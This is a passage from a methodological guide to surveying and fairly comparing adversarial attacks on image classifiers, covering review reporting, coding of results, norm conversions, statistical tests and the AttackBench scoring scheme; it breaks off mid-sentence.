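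According to the PRISMA statement, PRISMA is not a guide to conducting a review and should not be used to assess a review's quality. Authors can report all 27 items faithfully and still have run a poor search, but their report lets readers see that the search was poor.

Morshed and colleagues, who followed PRISMA, report finding 3,113 records in Google Scholar, 657 in Scopus and 159 in Web of Science, then removing 3,647 duplicates. But if the Google Scholar list had no repeats, at most 816 of the 3,929 records could be duplicates. For the reported figure to be right, each of the 282 remaining papers would have to appear about 14 times on average. The software may also have discarded irrelevant records, in which case the largest cut in the review followed no stated rule.

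Other problems appear further down. Morshed and colleagues say they retrieved 73 full texts, then say they could not retrieve 25 of them, so they lost a third of the promising papers for reasons unrelated to content. One exclusion criterion reads "These were removed during the eligibility check to maintain academic quality", but they don't explain what "these" were. They also make the harmless mistake of describing a separate eligibility stage, which the revised PRISMA folds into screening, according to *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a review from a neighbouring field.

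Alotaibi and Ahmed say that theirs is a narrative review and does not comply with PRISMA. However, they published a log of all 154 candidate papers, with their decisions and reasons for exclusion. Readers can find and challenge individual decisions, so in this respect the review is easier to check than the one that followed PRISMA.

They also list their own threats to validity. Nobody independently repeated the screening, the catalogue has few papers from security conferences, and the papers define attack success in three different ways. Because they developed their categories while collecting the papers, the categories were bound to fit. They missed an inconsistency in the size of the catalogue. The 50 papers exclude four attacks on diffusion language models and ten baselines that do not use diffusion in the abstract, but include all 14 in the methods section.

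### Choosing the question, the search terms and the rules

Suya and colleagues wanted to know which threat models researchers had studied, so they needed a broad search and could include papers with incomplete results. Someone asking which label-only attack needs the fewest queries against an ImageNet classifier can search more narrowly but needs a query count from every paper.

Keyword searches can miss papers because the field's vocabulary is inconsistent, so it is worth following citations too. Suya and colleagues found 164 attacks, 102 of which appeared at major conferences. Their keyword search covered only major conferences, so the other 62, or 38%, must have come from citations.

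Morshed and colleagues describe their subject as one-pixel and "ultra-sparse" attacks, but their search string requires either "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack". The search therefore misses a paper about changing five pixels unless it uses one of those phrases. A simple test is to list ten papers that certainly belong in the survey before running the search. If the search misses any of them, the terms need revising.

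A survey's inclusion rules can exclude the most useful evidence. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models for tabular data, leaves out papers that test robustness using only established attacks. That rule suits a survey that catalogues new attacks, but a survey that compares attacks would lose the evaluations by researchers who had no attack of their own to promote.

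### Screening and coding with a second person

Two people should screen independently and report how often they agreed. Raw agreement is misleading when most papers are easy to reject, so reviewers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed had two language-model agents rescreen their 154 candidate papers from titles and short summaries, telling one to exclude doubtful papers and the other to include them. The agents agreed on 89.6% of the papers, against 52.5% expected by chance, which gives κ = (0.896 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.781. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that this tests how clear their inclusion rule is and does not replace agreement between human reviewers.

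Agreement between coders needs to be checked separately for each field. Two coders will nearly always agree on a paper's year but may often disagree on whether an attack is "white-box", so a single kappa for the whole sheet would hide disagreement on the fields that matter.

The row below codes one result from the settings and results table of Wang and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | I-FGSM |
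| Who ran the test | authors of a later survey |
| Technique | gradient-based |
| Victim and task | VGG-16, classification |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 |
| Feedback from the victim | none |
| Error wanted | any wrong label |
| Images | 1,000, compatible with ImageNet, resized to 224 × 224 |
| Budget | ℓ∞, 16/255 |
| Steps | 10, each of 1.6/255 |
| Printer and camera | not applicable |
| Success rate | 36.5% |
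| Denominator | all adversarial examples |
| Victim's clean accuracy on these images | not reported |
| Running time | not reported |

"Not reported" should mean that the coder looked and found nothing, "not applicable" that there is nothing to find, and an empty cell that nobody has looked yet. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of 289 publications, distinguishes these cases. It marks experimental fields as not applicable for 58 publications and calculates how common each experimental practice is among the other 231. Dividing by all 289 would make every practice look a fifth rarer than it is.

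When a cell is "not reported", the coder should check the appendix and any released code, then write to the authors, and note where the answer came from. If the coder fills the gap with the value customary in the field, later readers of the sheet can't tell the guess from a reported figure.

The coder can sometimes report a range for the success rate. If VGG-16 classified all 1,000 clean images correctly, the attack succeeded on 36.5% of them. If clean accuracy was 90% and the initial errors stayed wrong, it succeeded on 1 − 0.635/0.9, or 29.4%, of the initially correct images. The coder could also run VGG-16 on the clean images and label the result as the coder's own measurement. The running time can't be bounded this way, so the coder should keep the row in the survey but exclude it from any comparison of running time, and note how many rows were excluded for this reason.

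### Grouping by technique or by threat model

Wang and colleagues sort transfer attacks into six classes by technique, such as transforming the image before computing the gradient or attacking several surrogate models at once. The grouping makes it easy to see what a new attack adds to earlier ones that use the same technique.

Grouping attacks by technique hides how much access the attacker has. "Gradient estimation", for example, covers both attacks with access to every score and attacks with access to only a label. Suya and colleagues criticise two earlier surveys for grouping attacks by method and then drawing conclusions from published results obtained under incompatible threat models. Their grid of threat models also shows gaps as empty cells, which a list of techniques can't do.

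Grouping attacks by threat model hides how they relate to each other. One cell of that grid contains attacks that stabilise gradients, transform images, change the loss or modify the surrogate, and an attacker can use several of these at once. Wang and colleagues ran most of their image transformations on top of MI-FGSM, the gradient attack with momentum. Ranking one of these transformations against a different gradient attack therefore compares two combined techniques with one. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a class and separately testing how well attacks from different classes combine.

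Wei and colleagues group physical attacks by the object that carries the pattern, such as a sticker, clothing or a light. Their overview table also gives the task, venue and year, but not the attacker's access to the model, so a reader can't regroup the attacks by threat model without going back to the papers. The choice of grouping matters much less if the coding sheet has separate columns for the object and the attacker's access, because readers can then sort the attacks by either one.

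### Scoring quality

Morshed and colleagues gave each study a score from 1 to 5 based on reproducibility, variety of datasets and methodological rigour. Most scored 4 or 5, so the score is little help in telling them apart. The team rated 28 of the 32 studies as reproducible, although only two had complete code repositories. "Reproducible" seems to mean that the paper describes the method well enough for someone to try it.

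Citations are a poor measure of quality. A recent paper has had no time to collect them, and an old attack may have hundreds because it is an easy baseline to beat. Morshed and colleagues say they did not use citations to compute their scores, and found little relationship between citations and scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed do consider citations, since one of their eight quality questions asks whether "venue or citation visibility" is consistent with serious peer review.

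Separate yes-or-no entries are more useful than a total score. They can record whether the code is available, whether the paper reports clean accuracy, and whether older attacks were tuned as carefully as the new one. A paper with excellent code and badly tuned baselines may get the same total as one with poor code and well-tuned baselines, but only the second offers a fair comparison.

### Why averages fail and what to keep

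It is natural to want an average success rate for each attack. Suppose four papers report the following percentages for attacks A and B:

| Paper | Images | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | ImageNet | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | CIFAR-10 | 65 | not tested |
| 4 | CIFAR-10 | 68 | not tested |
| Average | | 52 | 45 |

Attack B does better than attack A in both papers that tested the two, but A has the higher average because more of its results come from the easier dataset. The gap between datasets in this example is realistic. Morshed and colleagues cite success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 and around 16% on ImageNet for the original one-pixel attack.

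Weighting papers by their number of images doesn't help. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, far smaller than a 52-point difference between datasets. The weighted average would look precise but still mix different quantities.

A range can mislead in the same way. In their comparison of methods, Morshed and colleagues give a success rate of 42–71% for the standard search algorithm on "CIFAR-10, ImageNet", but this range omits the 16% they cite elsewhere. They also list a rate of 83% for the CriPI attack, which changed five pixels. They do warn readers not to treat the reported rates as a ranking.

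Three kinds of evidence can still be useful when papers differ. The most valuable is the difference between attacks tested in the same paper. In this example, B beat A by 10 points in one paper and by 5 in another. The survey still needs to record who ran each test, since B's inventors had a reason to tune B more carefully.

Counting what researchers have studied is also safe. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 13 papers in their catalogue used ImageNet and two used CIFAR-10. Such counts show where the evidence is thin, even if the papers' success rates aren't comparable.

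Counting missing fields is also useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main results table, which covers attacks on language and vision-language models, lists the query budget as "not reported" for eight of ten papers. Some of the eight are white-box attacks. The right entry for those depends on whether "queries" include gradient computations, so the coding sheet has to define the term.

### Errors that spread through a literature

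A survey can still count the same study twice after duplicate records have been removed. Page and colleagues distinguish a record (a database entry), a report (a document) and a study (the investigation), and a preprint and its conference version are two reports of one study. Software that matches titles and years can easily miss that they belong together, because the dates may differ. The founding paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared in 2013, but both Suya and colleagues and Wei and colleagues date it to 2014. Each study should have one permanent identifier, with all its versions listed under it, and the coder should record which version the numbers came from. Identifiers also prevent citation errors such as one in Morshed and colleagues, where a passage credits a bee-inspired attack to the reference number assigned to Web of Science.

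Weak baselines are harder to spot. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, a query-based attack that also uses surrogate models, compared it with the Square attack, which uses none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, and Square needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square the same four surrogates in a simple way. They built adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried them on the victim model, and ran Square only on the images where that failed. This combined attack needed 117 queries on average and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

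Copying the figure of 2,317 into a new table as the baseline for attacks with surrogates repeats the unfair comparison. For each baseline, the coding sheet should therefore record whether the authors ran it or copied the number, and whether it had the same access as the new attack. When Wang and colleagues tested published transfer attacks and established baselines under the same conditions, some of the attacks did not beat the baselines.

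Unpublished failures are the hardest results to find. A researcher whose new attack loses to an old one has little reason to write it up, so published comparisons probably favour new attacks. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to assess the bias from missing results. Medical reviewers can search registers for trials that never led to a paper, but attack researchers rarely register their experiments in advance, which makes the bias hard to assess here. Restricting a survey to journals and conference proceedings, as Morshed and colleagues did, probably makes it worse. Preprints, theses and papers that propose a defence may contain some of the missing failures, although defence researchers have the opposite incentive, because a failed attack makes their defence look strong.

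## Deciding whether results from different papers can be set side by side

A finished coding sheet may hold dozens of success rates for attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and it is tempting to sort them from highest to lowest. The resulting order is meaningful only if the tests were alike. Before putting two published rates in the same column, check that nine things match:

| What must match | Two results match if | Repair without rerunning the attack |
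|---|---|---|
| Victim weights | both attacks ran on the same saved model, not just the same architecture | none |
| Images | both used the same image files | keep only the shared images, if both papers give results per image |
| Preprocessing | both resized and cropped the images in the same way | none |
| Goal | the same wrong labels count as success | count targeted successes as untargeted ones, but not the reverse |
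| Norm | both limited the same norm | measure the other norm on published adversarial images |
| ε | both used the same limit on the same pixel scale | convert the scale, or read the rate off a plot of robust accuracy against ε |
| Access | both attackers had the same feedback, data and surrogates | none |
| Compute | both had the same number of model calls, or the same running time | read the rate off a plot of success against calls or time |
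| Success rule | both used the same denominator and definition of an error | recalculate from clean accuracy |

Rerunning both attacks on the same victim model can fix most of these mismatches if their code has been released. The result is a new measurement, and the code needs checking too. Cinà and colleagues tested several software versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 limit. They scored each version from 0 to 100%, where 100% means that for every image it matched the smallest perturbation found by any tested attack. The original code scored 90.9%, and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its allowance of model calls before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

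Mismatches in preprocessing and victim models are easy to miss. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks that work without the victim's weights, tested transfer attacks on a public set of 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images, with ResNet-50 as one of the surrogates. Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and ResNet-50, but they shrank their images to 224 × 224 pixels, while *BlackboxBench* lists its images at 299 × 299.

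The two benchmarks also average over different victims. Zheng and colleagues use 17 ImageNet models, while Wang and colleagues use 13 models and defences, including the ResNet-50 whose gradients the attacks had used. I-FGSM has an average success rate of 27.7% over all 13, but 21.7% without ResNet-50. A fair comparison between the two benchmarks would use one victim at a time, after checking that both used the same weights for it. For similar reasons, results for patches pasted into photographs belong in a separate table from results for printed patches.

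"The same compute" can mean equal steps or equal time, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks on DenseNet-201, including two variants of the momentum attack MI-FGSM. After 100 steps each, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, and came out ahead when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Both comparisons are valid, but the second is more useful to someone who wants the most successes in a fixed time.

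### Conclusions that survive a mismatch

Results from different tests can sometimes still show that one attack is at least as strong as another. Suppose attacks A and B were tested on the same victim model and images, with the same goal and success rule, and A had no advantage over B in feedback, queries, data, surrogates, computation or perturbation budget. If A succeeded at least as often as B, it is at least as strong under B's conditions, because an attacker with B's extra resources could run A without using them.

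SignFlip, a label-only attack, mostly beat the top-k attack built by Suya and colleagues, which also uses the top label's score. An attacker who can see that score would therefore usually do better to ignore it and run SignFlip. But if the top-k attack had won, its advantage might have come from the score rather than from a better search.

An attack that succeeds at a small ε also succeeds at any larger ε under the same norm. If attack A fools a model on 70% of images at 4/255, the same altered images also lie within 8/255, so A can reach at least 70% success there. If attack B has at least as much access and compute as A but fools the same model on only 60% of the same images at 8/255, A is the stronger attack at 8/255.

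This lower bound applies to the success rate an ideal attacker could reach, and rerunning A with the larger budget may give a lower rate. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to any single pixel value while keeping the total ℓ1 budget fixed. Every perturbation that meets the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap cannot help an ideal attacker. But on an ImageNet Vision Transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Shirian and colleagues attribute such increases to the search, which has limited computation and can work better in a smaller region.

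A targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, provided the target differs from the correct label. A targeted success rate is therefore a lower bound on the untargeted rate, though possibly a very loose one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes targeted transfer between ImageNet models as far less successful than untargeted transfer. Many studies report only untargeted transfer and do not examine which wrong labels the victim models output, so their results cannot be used to estimate targeted success.

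Two attacks can't be ranked from their results when each has an advantage the other lacks, such as surrogate models for one and a larger query budget for the other. They also can't be ranked when only one has an advantage and that one wins, as in the original comparison of ODS-RGF, which had surrogates, with Square, which had none.

### Converting between norms

An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets an attacker change every pixel value by ε. If an image has d values, the ℓ2 norm of that change is

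√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √(dε²) = ε√d

An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows an ℓ2 change of up to ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74. The same limit allows about 12.2 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and about 16.2 at 299 × 299. Resizing the images therefore alters the largest ℓ2 change that a fixed ε allows.

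In the other direction, an ℓ2 limit of r lets an attacker spend the whole budget on one pixel value, so the largest ℓ∞ change is r itself. For CIFAR-10 this gives:

| If an attack succeeds within | Success is also possible within |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | ℓ2 of 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ of 2.3/255 | ℓ2 of 0.5 |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | ℓ∞ of 0.5, or about 128/255 |

A success rate at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 cannot be ranked against one at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, because each limit allows changes that the other rules out. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 breaks the ℓ2 limit, and changing one value by 0.5 breaks the ℓ∞ limit.

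Converting a limit from one norm to another gives only a worst-case bound. If the altered images are public, a reader can measure every norm directly and may find that one result satisfies limits in several norms. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Shirian and colleagues ran APGD with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and changed no single value by more than 2/255. The attack succeeded on 98.26% of the images that an undefended WideResNet had classified correctly. The square of the ℓ2 norm is never more than the ℓ1 norm times the ℓ∞ norm, so each of these perturbations has an ℓ2 norm of at most √(4 × 2/255), or about 0.18. The best possible success rate on those images is therefore at least 98.26% under an ℓ1 limit of 4, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 0.18.

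Converting the size of a perturbation from one norm to another may greatly understate the attack's strength under the new norm, because the search was not designed to keep that norm small. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that even under the intended norm, the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance that would work. They keep a separate curve of robust accuracy for each norm. Even within one norm, a ranking of models at one ε may not hold at another.

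### How the choice of images affects success

**Image size.** At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, a larger image may make a white-box attack easier, because small changes across many pixels add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. But it may slow a query-based attack, because an attacker without gradients has more directions to search.

**Number of classes.** CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of having more classes. Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks on two undefended architectures for each dataset, with the same ℓ1 budget and no cap. Success was higher on CIFAR-100 in five of the six pairs, by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points, and 4.2 points lower in the sixth. Having ten times as many classes made little difference here, but most of the rates were above 90%, which left little room for an increase.

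**Target class.** Some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others. Getting a model to mistake one breed of sled dog for another is probably easier than getting it to mistake the dog for a teapot. A paper that always targets the model's second most likely label therefore sets an easier task than one that targets the least likely. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) left targeted attacks out of a large comparison partly for this reason. The ImageNet-compatible set avoids the problem by supplying a target label with every image.

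A reader can adjust for the change in denominator when a paper excludes images that the attacked model already misclassifies. Adjusting is harder if a paper keeps only images that several models all classify correctly, as some may do. Zheng and colleagues found that the images hardest to attack lie far from the model's decision boundary, the point at which its predicted label changes. Requiring several models to be correct probably removes many images near a boundary, so the remaining set is harder to attack.

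Most attacks on ImageNet are tested on a small part of its 50,000 validation images, typically one from each of the 1,000 classes. Zheng and colleagues drew five such subsets at random and ran query-based and transfer attacks on each. Success rates and query counts varied little between subsets, and the ranking of the attacks agreed with their main results. Individual images varied greatly in how hard they were to attack. On some, every query-based attack failed or needed very many queries.

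A set of 1,000 random images averages out differences in how easily individual images can be attacked, but a small or hand-picked set may not. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the choice of images strongly affects both the success of transfer attacks and the size of the perturbation they need. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Pestana, Liu and colleagues collected more than 15,000 ImageNet images that are unusually resistant to attack. A test set with many such images would make attacks look weak and defences look strong. Pestana and colleagues also warn that the relative performance of two algorithms can depend on the dataset, which is a more serious problem than a shift in all the success rates.

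### Rankings on different datasets

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a ranking carries over. If n attacks are ranked on two datasets without ties, and D is the difference between an attack's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

Sheatsley and colleagues used this measure in a study of 576 white-box attacks. They split well-known attacks into parts, such as the loss function and the method for choosing each step, and recombined the parts in every possible way. They ranked the attacks on seven datasets, three of which contain images. These are CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). Under an ℓ∞ limit, the MNIST ranking carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 ranking did not carry over to any other dataset under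 any of the three norms they tried.

Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to image size, since CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have 784. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 also differs in its colours, subjects and the models trained on it, so one dataset is not enough to isolate the cause. Their correlations also cover all 576 combinations, including many that nobody would choose, so the order among the best attacks may be more or less stable than the overall order.

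Attack rankings can change with the victim model, even on the same images. On MNIST with an ℓ2 limit, the ten best attacks against an undefended model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against a model trained on adversarial examples.

The tables published by Cinà and colleagues show how established attacks rank on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under ℓ0, the same five attacks lead on both datasets and only the fourth and fifth swap places, so the Spearman correlation is 0.9. Under ℓ∞, four attacks appear in both top fives, and their correlation is only 0.2. But these four all score between 97% and 99.2% on ImageNet, where a tiny change in score can move an attack several places, so the low correlation is not much of a reason to distrust the ranking.

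*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises the same benchmark, concludes that a small group of attacks consistently leads on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is good evidence that the leaders on CIFAR-10 remain strong on ImageNet, but weaker evidence that no other attack would overtake them there. To save computation, Cinà and colleagues left some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 out of the ImageNet tests, so they could have missed an attack that is poor on small images but excellent on large ones.

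More recent results include a much larger change. Shirian and colleagues tested APGD, FMN and SLIDE without a cap, and the attacks finished in that order on all four undefended CIFAR models. On ImageNet they used a larger ℓ1 budget, and the order changed:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 96.04% | 89.03% | 63.50% |
| FMN | 95.98% | 89.69% | 76.00% |
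| SLIDE | 90.80% | 86.29% | 71.12% |
| ρ with the CIFAR-10 order | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Correlations based on only three attacks are crude, so the gaps between the attacks' scores are more informative. APGD and FMN swapped ranks on ResNet-50, but they differ by only 0.66 points, which could easily be noise. On the Vision Transformer, APGD fell from first to last and trailed FMN by 12.5 points. Both ImageNet models were given the same kind of images, so much of that change probably comes from the architecture rather than the dataset. A CIFAR-10 ranking is useful for choosing which attacks to try on ImageNet, but not for reliably picking the single best one.

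### How much a success rate can vary by chance

A different random sample of images would have given a slightly different success rate. For a rate p measured on n independently chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval is widest at a rate of 50%:

| Images | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

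Testing ten times as many images narrows a rate's confidence interval by a factor of only about three. The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. If two papers each draw their own 1,000 images and report rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±4.4 points, so a 3-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the attack could never fail. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI models, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. A Wilson interval runs from 99.6% to 100% for 1,000 successes out of 1,000, and from 96.3% to 100% for 100 out of 100.

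Repeating a randomized attack on the same images does not increase the sample size. *ARMOR++* (2026), which tests attacks on detectors of faked images, ran each method with three random seeds on sets of about 700 images. It took the majority result for each image and based its confidence intervals on the number of images rather than three times that number. It reports variation between seeds separately.

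These intervals account only for the choice of images. They do not account for a differently trained copy of the victim model, better tuning of one attack, or the chance that researchers who used the same 1,000 images for years may have kept the methods that happened to work on them.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose attack A succeeds on 62% of 1,000 images and attack B on 60% of the same 1,000. Treating the rates as independent gives a difference of 2 points with an interval of about ±4.3, so A's lead could easily be chance. But the attacks faced the same easy and hard images, and a paired test takes advantage of that. McNemar's test ignores the images on which both attacks succeed or both fail. If b is the number on which only A succeeds and c the number on which only B succeeds, the test statistic is

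χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here are two sets of outcomes that produce the same pair of success rates:

| | Attacks disagree on 80 images | Attacks disagree on 280 images |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 570 | 470 |
| Only A succeeds | 50 | 150 |
| Only B succeeds | 30 | 130 |
| Both fail | 350 | 250 |
| Success rates | 62% and 60% | 62% and 60% |
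| χ² | 400/80 = 5.0 | 400/280 = 1.4 |
| p-value | 0.025 | 0.23 |

A beats B by 20 images in both columns, but the lead is significant only in the left-hand one. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Getting 50 heads in 80 tosses is fairly unusual, while getting 150 in 280 is not.

The interval for A's lead is 2 ± 1.7 points with 80 disagreements and 2 ± 3.3 points with 280. Reporting this interval alongside the p-value helps because a significant difference can still be too small to matter.

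Two published percentages are not enough to run a paired test. With success rates of 62% and 60%, the two attacks could have different outcomes on anywhere from 20 to 780 of the 1,000 images, and the difference in rates is significant only if that number is 104 or fewer. Authors can publish a file with one row per image that records whether each attack succeeded. Later researchers who use the same images and victim model can then run a paired test without rerunning the old attack.

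McNemar's test needs yes-or-no outcomes, but a paired bootstrap can compare perturbation sizes or query counts. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, draws 10,000 random samples of its test images with replacement and uses the same sampled images for every method. The spread of the differences between two methods across these samples shows how much a gap depends on the choice of images.

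When many pairs of attacks are tested, some differences will look significant by chance. Ten attacks make 45 pairs, so at the 5% level two or three would probably look significant even if all ten attacks were equally strong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/45 = 0.0011. At that threshold, the split of 50 to 30 would no longer be significant. *ARMOR++* uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, a less strict version, for its 12 comparisons with older attacks. A paper that tests a new attack against a dozen others and highlights its one significant win should make a similar correction.

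## Ranking white-box attacks under an equal budget

White-box attacks are the easiest to compare fairly, because anyone with a model's weights can run them all on the same images instead of relying on figures from different papers. The tester still has to put fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on one scale and decide how much computation each attack may use. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores attacks by their robustness curves and gives every attack the same query budget.

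### From one figure to a curve

Let dₓ be the size of the smallest change with which an attack fools the model on image x. If the model was wrong to begin with, dₓ is 0, and if the attack fails, dₓ is infinite. Robust accuracy at ε is then

ρ(ε) = share of images with dₓ > ε

Plotting ρ against ε gives the attack's robustness curve, which starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack makes the curve fall at smaller ε. The figures usually reported for fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks are single points on this curve. The success rate at ε = 8/255 is one minus the curve's value there, and the median perturbation size is the ε at which the curve crosses 50%.

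Single points can disagree about which attack is stronger. Here are the distances that two imaginary attacks find on ten images, two of which the model misclassifies anyway:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 | fails |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
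| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Attack A has a smaller median perturbation than attack B (0.055 against 0.11) and a higher success rate at ε = 0.07 (60% against 20%). At ε = 0.25, B has the higher success rate (90% against 70%). The two success-rate curves cross between these values, so the ranking depends on the ε used for the comparison.

The right-hand end of the curve is useful for finding faults. An attack allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a different one. A's failure on image 10 therefore points to a problem with the attack or its code that would not show up in its median or its success rate at 0.07.

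### Running every attack on the same terms

AttackBench leaves the attack's own code alone. It wraps the victim model in a layer of software that monitors every call the attack makes. Cinà and colleagues describe how the wrapper treats each image:

1. It identifies the image by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. Results for the same image can then be matched even if another attack processes the images in a different order, and other researchers can check that they have the right images without anyone redistributing them.
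2. It counts forward passes, in which the model turns the image into class scores, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.
3. After 2,000 passes in total, it returns a correct prediction to every further forward pass and a gradient of zero to every backward pass. The attack can run to the end without crashing, but it makes no more progress.
4. It keeps the smallest successful change that occurred at any point in the run.

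A plain gradient attack uses one forward and one backward pass per step, so the budget allows 1,000 steps. Counting only steps would be unfair because some attacks do much more computation per step. The original code for FAB, a minimum-norm attack, made 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes against an undefended CIFAR-10 model under an ℓ2 limit.

AttackBench keeps the smallest perturbation each attack finds, whereas attack software often returns the last result even when an earlier one was better. Because AttackBench ranks each attack by its best result, someone who runs the same library code without AttackBench's wrapper may get larger perturbations than the ranking suggests.

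A minimum-norm attack produces dₓ directly, but a fixed-budget attack only succeeds or fails at the ε it is given. AttackBench therefore runs a fixed-budget attack ten times per image to search for the smallest ε that works. Under ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If the attack needs 2.7/255 on some image, it fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, so the search then tries 3/255, 2.5/255, 2.75/255 and so on. After ten runs, the remaining interval is about 0.016/255 wide.

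*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had used a search of this kind to draw curves for fixed-budget attacks. According to Cinà and colleagues, readers of that benchmark had to compare the curves by eye, which is hard when the curves cross.

### The optimality score

AttackBench summarizes each curve by the area beneath it from zero to a limit ε₀. Each image adds to the curve's height until ε reaches dₓ, so the area equals the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. A smaller area means a stronger attack.

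An area means little by itself, because it also depends on the model's accuracy and robustness. AttackBench therefore compares it with the best result from a pool of attacks. For each image, the pool's distance is the smallest that any tested attack found, as in the last row of the table above. The limit ε₀ is the ε at which the pool's curve reaches zero, which is the pool's distance on its hardest image. If ρ(0) is clean accuracy, the optimality score of attack a on one model is

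score = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of the pool)

The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area of a box whose height is the clean accuracy, ρ(0), and whose width is ε₀. An attack that never succeeded would have a flat curve along the top of this box and score 0, while one that matched the pool on every image would score 1. In the published formula, the height is given as ρ(ε₀), which should not be taken literally because the pool's robust accuracy at ε₀ is zero. Scionis and colleagues, who call the score the Attack Optimality Index, write ρ(0).

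In the example, clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 0.5, so the box has an area of 0.40. Attack A's distances total 1.60, counting its failure as 0.50. Dividing by the ten images gives an area of 0.16. The pool's area is 0.10, so A's score is (0.40 − 0.16) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. Attack B has an area of 0.14 and scores 0.26/0.30, or about 0.87. B ranks higher despite its larger median because A does very badly on four of the images.

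Finally, AttackBench averages each attack's scores over several models, so that an attack can't reach the top by suiting just one of them, and ranks attacks by this average separately for each norm and dataset. When somebody adds a new attack, AttackBench updates the pool's distances and recalculates every score from stored results, without rerunning the old attacks.

### Which attacks lead

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks, using the authors' original code where they could and versions from six software libraries. Counting each norm separately, this made 102 implementations: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. They ran all 102 against five CIFAR-10 models on the full test set of 10,000 images. They then ran 35 of them against four ImageNet models on 5,000 random validation images. Every attack was free to produce any wrong label. These are the leaders, with average scores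 as percentages:

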